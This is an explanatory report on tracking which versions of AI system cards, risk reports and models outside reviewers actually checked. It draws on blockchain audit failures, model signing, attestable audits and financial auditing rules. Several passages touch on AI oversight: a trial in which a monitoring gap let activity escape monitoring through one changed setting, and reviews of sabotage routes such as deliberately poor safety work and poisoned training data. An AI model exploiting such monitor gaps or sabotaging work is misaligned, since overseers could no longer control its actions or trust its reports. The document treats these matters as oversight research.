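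In *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack* (Tong), the security firm Zellic relays the explanation of the auditor, Quantstamp, that the faulty code was added after the audit had begun. Tong also compared the code on the blockchain with the audited version. Quantstamp had audited only 18.6% of the running code in the file that checked messages, and the differences included major changes to the function that attackers later exploited.

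Zellic sells audits, and it made this comparison after the attack, when it knew where to look. The percentage of code that changed is also a poor measure of danger, because most of the changes may have been harmless. But the audited version and the running code were both publicly available, so a customer with the right skills could have discovered in July that the audit did not cover much of the code that protected their money.

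Quantstamp may still have come close to finding the problem. Rekt's *Nomad Bridge* reports that one issue in the audit foreshadowed a similar flaw, and that the auditors wrote, "We believe the Nomad team has misunderstood the issue". The available accounts do not establish whether Nomad wrote the June update to fix that issue. If it did, the obvious safeguard would have been a second check of the fix, like the one at Connext.

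Others trace the fault at least partly to the contract's settings, which naming a commit would not fully cover. The FTC attributes it to the interaction between the new code and an existing entry in the contract's starting settings. CertiK's *Nomad Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* blames the settings and argues that auditors would have had difficulty finding the mistake in a conventional audit, because they assume that the client will choose the correct settings. CertiK sells a service for checking contracts after release, but its point applies beyond Nomad. A commit identifies the code, but the same code can be safe with some settings and disastrous with others. Test results for an AI model also depend on its configuration.

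Nomad agreed to settle. Under the proposed order, which the FTC published for comment, Nomad would have to stop misrepresenting its security, get an independent assessment of its security programme every two years and return the recovered money. The FTC alleges that advertising phrases such as "security-first" were misleading, but it doesn't accuse Nomad of misdescribing the audit.

### Euler: a flaw that one auditor never saw and another missed

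The attack on Euler Finance, a lending service that also ran on smart contracts, was superficially similar. On 13 March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million, according to CertiK's *Euler Finance Incident Analysis*. The attacker exploited donateToReserves, a function that let customers give some of their deposits to Euler. When Euler added the function the year before, it forgot to include a check that donors could still repay their loans. The attacker borrowed heavily, gave away deposits to make one account insolvent, and used a second account to buy the first account's assets at a discount.

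Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that Euler had six auditors. One of them, Omniscia, said afterwards that none of its audits had covered the vulnerable function. CryptoPotato quotes Omniscia as adding that a different outside audit was responsible for the vulnerable code. The Paypers' *Euler Finance falls victim to a flash loan attack* reports that this other audit reviewed and approved the code. The auditor did not notice the missing check.

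Euler had changed its code after some audits, but it had the fatal change reviewed before releasing it. Someone who read "audited by six firms" would not have known that at least one of those firms had never examined this function. A list of the commits each firm reviewed would have made that clear, but it would not have protected Euler's customers. The auditor who missed the flaw could have signed an accurate statement naming the exact commit and entered it in a public log, and the code would still have been unsafe.

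### Signing AI models

AI developers have begun to adopt the first part of this system. In June 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a standard way to sign AI models. Its writers worked at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. OpenSSF is a foundation for open-source software security.

A large model usually consists of many files. The signing tool hashes each file and records its path and hash in a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The publisher then signs the manifest. A user who downloads the model can check the files and the publisher's identity with one command. The OpenSSF tool accepts models of any size and format.

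NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google (2025) hopes to extend signing to training datasets, and then to tamper-proof model records that both people and software can read. Those records would be a natural place to list outside tests.

An OMS signature alone shows only that the files are the publisher's and have not changed since they were signed. The signature would be most useful for open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b. SecureBio could have tested a copy, named the hash of its manifest and signed the result, and anyone who downloaded the model could have confirmed that they had the files SecureBio tested. But most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic use models on the companies' own computers and never receive files to hash.

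In an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif writes that no system in commercial use signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version and its training data. The proposal would create a chain of signed statements from the training data to the answer.

### Attestable audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that does part of this, described in *Attestable Audits*. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed section of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. A secure chip can sign a statement identifying exactly which software is running inside. The setup would let a developer and an auditor cooperate without the developer revealing the model or the auditor revealing the test questions.

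The process has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large, the sealed environment makes a compressed copy, and the chip signs a statement linking the hashes of the two.
2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files. The environment runs the test, and the chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the score. The statement then goes into a public log.
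3. **Use.** A customer sends a question to a model in another sealed environment, which first checks that the model's hash matches the audited one. The answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its score.

None of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied gave customers a way to verify that they were using the evaluated model. The last step addresses this gap and would also catch honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong checkpoint.

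Schnabl and colleagues tried the system on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 prompts from each of three tests. The tests covered general knowledge, summarising and harmful answers. They ran a compressed model in the sealed environment and on an ordinary processor, and an uncompressed one on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI:

| | Sealed environment | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
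|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge (correct) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Harmful answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of using a graphics chip, but their figures suggest it was nearly 50 times. The lower number matches the cost on an ordinary processor without the sealed environment. They expect a version on suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they did not build one.

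The cost may matter less than the model's size. The graphics chips that Schnabl and colleagues considered could not share a sealed environment, so a model too large for one chip would still have to be audited in compressed form. They suggest that the signed link between the compressed and full models lets a developer present the result as a "valid approximation" for the full model. The link proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, and in this experiment the compressed model answered noticeably fewer questions correctly. Apollo's "representative" checkpoints also raise the question of whether the tested version behaves like the one it stands in for.

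Users also have to trust the company that made the secure hardware, and researchers have broken some sealed environments. The prototype runs automated tests with a numerical score. It would need considerable changes to support a red teamer who spends several weeks inventing new attacks, and it can't check whether the argument in a risk report makes sense.

### Linking a redacted report to the full one

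Reviewers who read confidential passages also cannot use hashes to tell how the public report differs from the full one. The two files will have different hashes whether the developer removed one sentence or rewrote the conclusion.

The simplest solution is for the reviewers to receive both files and sign a statement that gives both hashes and confirms that the texts differ only in the marked redactions. METR made a similar comparison of the full and public texts of Anthropic's 2025 report. Adding the hashes would let readers confirm that they have the public file METR saw, though they would still have to trust METR about the comparison.

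Readers could check more if the developer hashed the report in pieces, using the same structure as a transparency log. Suppose a report has four paragraphs and the third is confidential. The developer hashes each paragraph and combines the hashes into a single root, which the reviewers recompute from the full text and include in their statement. The public report contains paragraphs one, two and four, and only the hash of paragraph three. A reader hashes the public paragraphs, adds the missing hash and recomputes the root. If the result matches the root in the reviewers' statement, the reviewers had the same three paragraphs. The roots would differ if Northfield had changed "everything" to "most" in paragraph two.

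Hashing alone may not keep a short paragraph secret. If the hidden paragraph were "The monitor missed 4% of attacks", someone could guess the wording, hash it with every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to each paragraph before hashing it, and publishing the strings only for the public paragraphs.

This method works for deletions but not for rewording. Replacement wording, which Anthropic also proposed in 2025, would not be part of the hashed text, so the developer would have to mark it as new and ask the reviewers to approve it separately. Even if the root matches, only people who have read the hidden paragraph can judge whether it weakens the argument in the other three.

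## Which later edits undermine a claim of review

When a published report differs from the reviewed version, readers need to know what changed and whether the change affects the reviewers' verdict. In most of the AI cases, they could not have learned this from the public record.

### How the cases compare

| Review | Is the reviewed version identified? | Is it available to the public? | Are the changes listed, with reasons? | Did the reviewers see the changes? |
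|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 pilot report | By date | Not the August draft; the last version was at or very near the published text | One correction explained, no list | Yes |
| Anthropic's two February 2026 reports, original reviews | Yes | Yes, apart from redactions | No later changes found | No later changes found |
| Sabotage report, updated review | By date | No | Only through the objections the reviewers withdrew | Yes, a day before they submitted the review |
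| Automated R&D section, updated review | No revised text existed | No | The reviewers described two expected changes | No |
| OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss | "Early draft", no date | No | The adopted advice, and reasons for rejecting three items | METR read the published paper |
| Early Claude Opus 4 | "Early snapshot", no date or identifier | No | The main change to training, with a probable cause | Apollo retested the model after release |

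Readers most often lack the reviewed version, but the four questions are not equally important. If the reviewers saw the final text, their verdict applies to what the public reads, and without the earlier drafts readers mainly can't see how the text changed. This is roughly the case for the 2025 pilot. If the reviewers did not see the final text, readers have to work out whether the verdict still applies, and a phrase such as "early draft" is little help.

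Every AI case leaves at least one question without a good answer. The auditors of Connext, a blockchain project, came closer by naming two versions, checking the first round of fixes and labelling a later fix as unverified.

### Three views and five edits

On a strict view, any edit after review voids the claim of review for the new text. On a materiality view, the review still took place, and only material changes need a new one. On an improvement view, edits that respond to the reviewers strengthen the claim because they show that the review worked.

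The next table shows how these views apply to five edits, assuming that outsiders had reviewed the document before each edit. The edit involving a caveat is invented, and the others resemble changes that Anthropic made to its cards and risk ratings.

| Edit | Strict view | Materiality view | Improvement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A semicolon becomes a comma | Claim void | Claim stands | Irrelevant |
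| A cheating rate goes from 5% to 19% | Claim void | Fresh review if the conclusion used the rate | Claim stronger if the reviewers found the error |
| Northfield deletes "we have not tested the monitor against evasion" | Claim void | Fresh review | Claim stronger if the reviewers asked for the test |
| "All future models" becomes "all future frontier models" | Claim void | Fresh review if the reviewers relied on the promise | Probably irrelevant |
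| A risk goes from "very low" to "low" | Claim void | Fresh review | Claim stronger if the reviewers argued for it |

The strict view requires no judgement, since a computer can compare two hashes. But it treats the semicolon and the changed risk rating alike. Anthropic edited the Opus 4.6 card on four days in its first month, and each edit would have voided a review of the whole card. This rule would give developers a reason to leave small mistakes uncorrected.

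Under the improvement view, developers get deserved credit for listening, but a revision made to satisfy reviewers can introduce a new fault, as happened at Connext. The view also doesn't cover edits made without outside prompting, such as Northfield's. It works best when the developer adopts the reviewers' own wording. For example, if Anthropic had copied METR's suggested sentence about the Opus 4.6 survey into the report, METR would hardly have needed to review it again.

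The materiality view is the most sensible of the three, but a developer can easily misapply it. The cause of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. When Anthropic changed "low" to "very low" in the summary of the Fable 5 card, it was correcting a slip, but the edit changed the summary's conclusion. The size of a correction is also a poor guide, because a tenth of a percentage point is trivial on most tests but matters if it moves a model across a threshold. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic wrote that the model had "roughly reached" the thresholds below which benchmarks alone could have ruled out the next safety level. A small correction to the scores on those tests could have mattered more than a large correction to the web-search scores.

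It also matters whether an edit changes a conclusion or the evidence for it. A developer can often add a caveat to a conclusion without losing the reviewers' support, because the claim becomes weaker. Reviewers who agreed that "the risk is very low", for example, would normally also accept "the risk is low or very low". Adding a caveat to the evidence is more serious. When Northfield changed "everything" to "most", it weakened the evidence but kept the conclusion, so the institute's agreement no longer covered the argument. If a caveat is deleted from either the conclusion or the evidence, the text should be reviewed again, because it now claims more than the reviewers accepted.

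Raising a risk rating after review can undermine the claim of review, even though the developer is admitting to more danger. If the reviewers agreed only that a very low risk was acceptable, and the developer raises the rating to low but still releases the model, it is arguing for a level of risk that the reviewers had not agreed to.

An edit that narrows a promise is the hardest to classify. Reviewers who judged only the current model may not have relied on a promise about future models, and if they didn't, their verdict still holds. Customers need to know about the change either way.

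Reviewers can make these judgements easier by recording what each part of their verdict depends on. In March 2026 METR rated 15 claims separately. It found that the claims about three routes to sabotage relied too heavily on Anthropic's assessment of the model's goals and behaviour. Those routes were deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoned training data, and sabotage of decisions in major governments. If Anthropic later corrected its assessment of the model, readers would know to doubt METR's partial agreement on those three routes first.

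The reviewers should decide whether an edit affects their verdict, so the developer has to tell them about every edit. A statement that names the version reviewed, such as "the institute reviewed the draft of 3 March", stays true after an edit. But a developer could still mislead people by printing it on a changed report without mentioning the change.

### What auditors do when accounts change

Financial auditors have long faced the same problem. A company may learn of a large lawsuit after the auditor signs but before the company publishes its accounts, or discover an error months later.

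ISA 560 is the international standard for such cases. The Financial Reporting Council, which sets British auditing standards, publishes the UK edition, *ISA (UK) 560* (2025). The date on an auditor's report means that the auditor considered the events it knew about up to that day. After signing, the auditor doesn't have to keep looking, but the company agrees at the start of the audit to report any relevant facts it learns before the accounts are issued.

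If the auditor learns of a fact that might have changed its report, it follows these steps:

1. It discusses the fact with the company's management and determines whether the accounts need amending.
2. If management amends them, the auditor examines the amendment and normally checks for other relevant events up to a new date.
3. It issues a new report, dated no earlier than the approval of the amended accounts.
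4. If the old accounts are already public, it reviews how management is informing the people who have them. The new report must mention the earlier one and point to an explanation of the amendment.

If management refuses to make a necessary amendment, the auditor can take action to stop people relying on its report. British auditors may also speak about the matter at the company's annual general meeting.

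#### A second date for the amended part

If management limits the amendment to the effects of one event, and the law allows this, the auditor can keep the original date and add a second one for that amendment alone. This is called dual dating, and it means the auditor does not have to repeat its search for later events across the whole company.

*AS 3110* sets a similar rule in the US. It is a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of listed US companies. Under it, an auditor might date a report "16 February, except for Note 9, as to which the date is 1 March". The auditor is then responsible for no event after 16 February except the one described in Note 9. If the auditor uses 1 March for the whole report, its responsibility for later events extends to that day.

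The PCAOB's rules also cover reports that an auditor reissues. If the reissued report keeps its original date, it does not imply that the auditor has examined anything since then. The company can disclose some later events in a separate note marked "Unaudited".

With dual dating, Northfield could have written, "The institute reviewed this report on 10 March, except for the description of the monitor, which it reviewed on 18 March." If the institute had not seen the new description, Northfield could have marked that passage "unreviewed".

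Australia does not allow this shortcut in audits under its Corporations Act. AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, notes that management may not restrict an amendment in this way, so the auditor may not restrict its checks either. There is good reason for similar caution with safety reports, because a flaw in a monitor could affect every argument that relies on it, whereas a lawsuit may affect only one note in the accounts.

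#### Errors discovered after publication

The PCAOB's *AS 2905* deals with facts that already existed when the auditor signed but came to light later. Once the auditor has established that the information is reliable, it asks whether its report would have been different, and whether people still relying on the accounts would think the information important. If the answer to both questions is yes, the company should tell those people. It can do so in three ways:

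- If it can quickly determine the effect, it issues revised accounts and usually explains why.
- If the next accounts are about to come out, it can make the correction there.
- If the investigation will take a long time, it warns people not to rely on the old accounts in the meantime.

If the company refuses, the auditor informs each board member. The auditor then normally tells the company to stop associating the auditor's report with the accounts, and warns regulators and anyone else it knows is relying on those accounts.

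The second option is relevant to Anthropic's uncorrected sabotage report. Anthropic could have waited for its August risk report if publication had been imminent, but METR published its criticism in March, and five months is a long time for readers to mistake the February text for the current one.

On the first page of its updated March review, METR mentions the earlier review and refers readers to an explanation of the differences, which is part of what an auditor would have done. Its updated May review would have broken the rule that an auditor can't sign off on amended accounts before management has approved them.

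Sometimes the mistake is in the audit. The PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, covers audit deficiencies discovered after the auditor has reported, unless people probably no longer rely on the report. The report's inclusion in the company's most recent required filing normally counts as evidence that people still rely on it. Reviewers of AI reports need a similar rule, under which METR would correct its own March account of Anthropic's employee survey.

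The comparison with auditing has limits, because accounts mostly describe a past period under agreed accounting rules, while a risk report predicts how a model will behave and how well its safeguards will work. Auditors also have legal backing that voluntary reviewers lack. METR can withdraw its support, but it can't make Anthropic tell the report's readers that it has done so.

### Findings that expire without an edit

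Auditors assume that old accounts stay the same unless someone amends them. But a model may change while its system card does not, so several recent proposals would make a finding expire when the model it describes changes.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues called for "living assessments, not stale PDFs". Under their proposal, each certification would specify the model version, safety settings and form of release it covered, and which changes would require another evaluation. The developer would warn auditors about upcoming changes. After a material change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until the auditors had looked again.

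Brundage and colleagues would check more often whatever changes faster. Auditors might examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each new training run or release when it happens, and use software to monitor a deployed model's behaviour continuously. They admit that there is no agreement on how large a change in ability should require a new certification, and they warn auditors against overreacting to small changes.

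They also want auditors to document the company's responses to draft findings and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. Readers could then see what the company objected to and how the auditors dealt with it.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) says that after an important change, the new assessment should identify which earlier conclusions the change may have affected and whether the evidence still supports them. It lists the discovery of a new attack method as one trigger for reassessment, so a test result can become outdated even if the developer has changed neither the model nor the document.

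#### An experiment on expiry

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how quickly one kind of finding went out of date. Language models read startup pitches and decided whether to invest and how much. Each study kept the pitch the same but varied the founder's name and university. Facchini tested models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

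In every run, founders from elite universities received more money, but the size of the gap changed. Of the four models tested in 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later, and its preference for elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. For the successor to another model, the gap in the amount invested fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in how often it invested grew nearly fivefold. An audit that measured only the amount would have recorded an improvement.

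The general finding still held a year later, but the numbers had changed. A review statement could make this distinction, for example by describing a refusal rate as specific to one version and a broader weakness as common to several. Facchini tested only investment decisions, and no company document shows whether the provider changed the model used in both tests between them.

The public documents Facchini collected show that customers can't rely on being told when a model changes. No provider's contract guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. Stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and in both cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice, the provider gave three months instead of six. From 8 October 2026, Google redirected requests for one model to its successor. It announced this in a changelog, but the model's answers didn't indicate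 the switch.

Facchini concludes that changes to a model should trigger new audits, and that every response should identify the version that produced it. Requiring a new audit when the model changes makes more sense than a fixed expiry date. In New York City, an audit of hiring software can count as evidence for up to a year, even if the provider replaces the underlying model a week later.

#### Reviewers who stay inside the company

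*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, usually at the developer's offices. The evaluators would work continuously and carry out extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would then publish its plan for responding.

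An early trial shows how this could catch an error like Northfield's. A METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. One monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting relabelled the activity and removed it from monitoring altogether. A reviewer who had only a document saying that the monitor covered everything could not have discovered this.

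The developer could redact sensitive information from the evaluators' reports but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may accidentally see trade secrets and that the assessments will take staff away from other work. Even with quarterly reports, the public could be reading three-month-old findings, so the evaluators would still need to date their findings and identify what they had examined.

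### A version record for an invented system card

Suppose Northfield later releases a model called Harrier and asks the same institute to review its system card. The institute examines the argument that Harrier is unlikely to help criminals or evade its monitor. Northfield keeps the following record on a separate web page, with the hashes shortened here to fit:

| Version | Date | Hash | Change | Reason | Who judged it material? | Did the reviewers confirm it? |
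|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 May | 5b0e…91d4 | Draft sent to the institute | Start of review | Not applicable | Reviewed in full by 22 May |
| 1.0 | 29 May | c27a…08fe | Deleted "we have not tested the monitor against evasion"; added test results | Northfield ran the test | Northfield and the institute | Yes, on 27 May |
| 1.1 | 3 June | 19d3…b6a0 | Corrected 11 spelling mistakes, listed separately | Proofreading | Nobody; both judged it minor | Yes, from the list |
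| 1.2 | 19 June | e844…3c57 | Refusals of criminal requests: 97% to 91% | Staff found a counting error | The institute; Northfield had called it minor | Yes, on 26 June; conclusion unchanged |
| 1.3 | 10 July | 70bf…d219 | "We will retest every model" became "every frontier model" | New company policy | Northfield | No; outside the scope of the review |
| 2.0 | 2 September | a6c1…4e8b | Risk of evading the monitor: "very low" to "low" | An incident in August | Northfield and the institute | Not yet |

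Northfield could then adapt the auditors' second date for its review statement: "The institute reviewed the card of 4 May. It later confirmed the changes in versions 1.0 to 1.2, but has not reviewed the new promise in version 1.3 or the new risk rating in version 2.0." Northfield would need to update this statement whenever it added a row.

The entry for version 1.2 is particularly useful because it records that Northfield thought six percentage points unimportant, but the institute wanted to check whether its conclusion still held. If it had recorded only Northfield's opinion, readers would have thought the correction was minor.

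The record covers changes to the system card. If Northfield changed Harrier itself, it would need a similar record for the model, listing the version and settings that outsiders had tested.

#### Delay

Northfield published versions 1.2 and 2.0 before the institute had confirmed them. Readers should not have to wait a week for a corrected refusal rate, and a worse risk rating is urgent. Northfield did wait before deleting the caveat, because that edit made the model look safer. A reasonable general rule would be to publish bad news at once, marked as unreviewed, but to get the reviewers' confirmation before publishing a more favourable claim.

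A final check need not add much work before release. An internal team at Anthropic commented on the final version of the company's report on dangerous capabilities for Opus 4.6. Letting outside reviewers do the same would take longer if they needed new evidence, but often they would need only the changed pages.

#### Confidentiality

Northfield can keep the draft of 4 May private, but even the description of a change may be sensitive. For example, the description "The monitor did not cover one team's tools" could help an attacker until Northfield fixes the gap. In that case, Northfield could publish the row without the sensitive details and add them after the fix. The institute could state whether the missing details affected its verdict.

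Some developers might object even to a record of changes, since OpenAI had METR delete a mention of changes to the gpt-oss draft. The developer and reviewer should therefore agree before the review begins that they may publish at least the date, subject and status of each change. Otherwise the developer could decide what to disclose after seeing which edits were embarrassing.

#### Reviewers' time

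Checking Northfield's spelling corrections might take the institute a few minutes, but checking fixes to evidence can take much longer. At Connext, checking the revised code alone took one auditor up to five days. A small nonprofit that reviewed several developers could soon spend much of its time rechecking old reports. If each developer paid for the extra work, the reviewers would also become more dependent on the companies they judge.

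Northfield and the institute could limit the burden by agreeing on a final date for checking edits, such as the day Harrier's successor is released. The card would stay online after that, and people might still use the model. Northfield could keep correcting the card but would have to mark each new edit as unreviewed.
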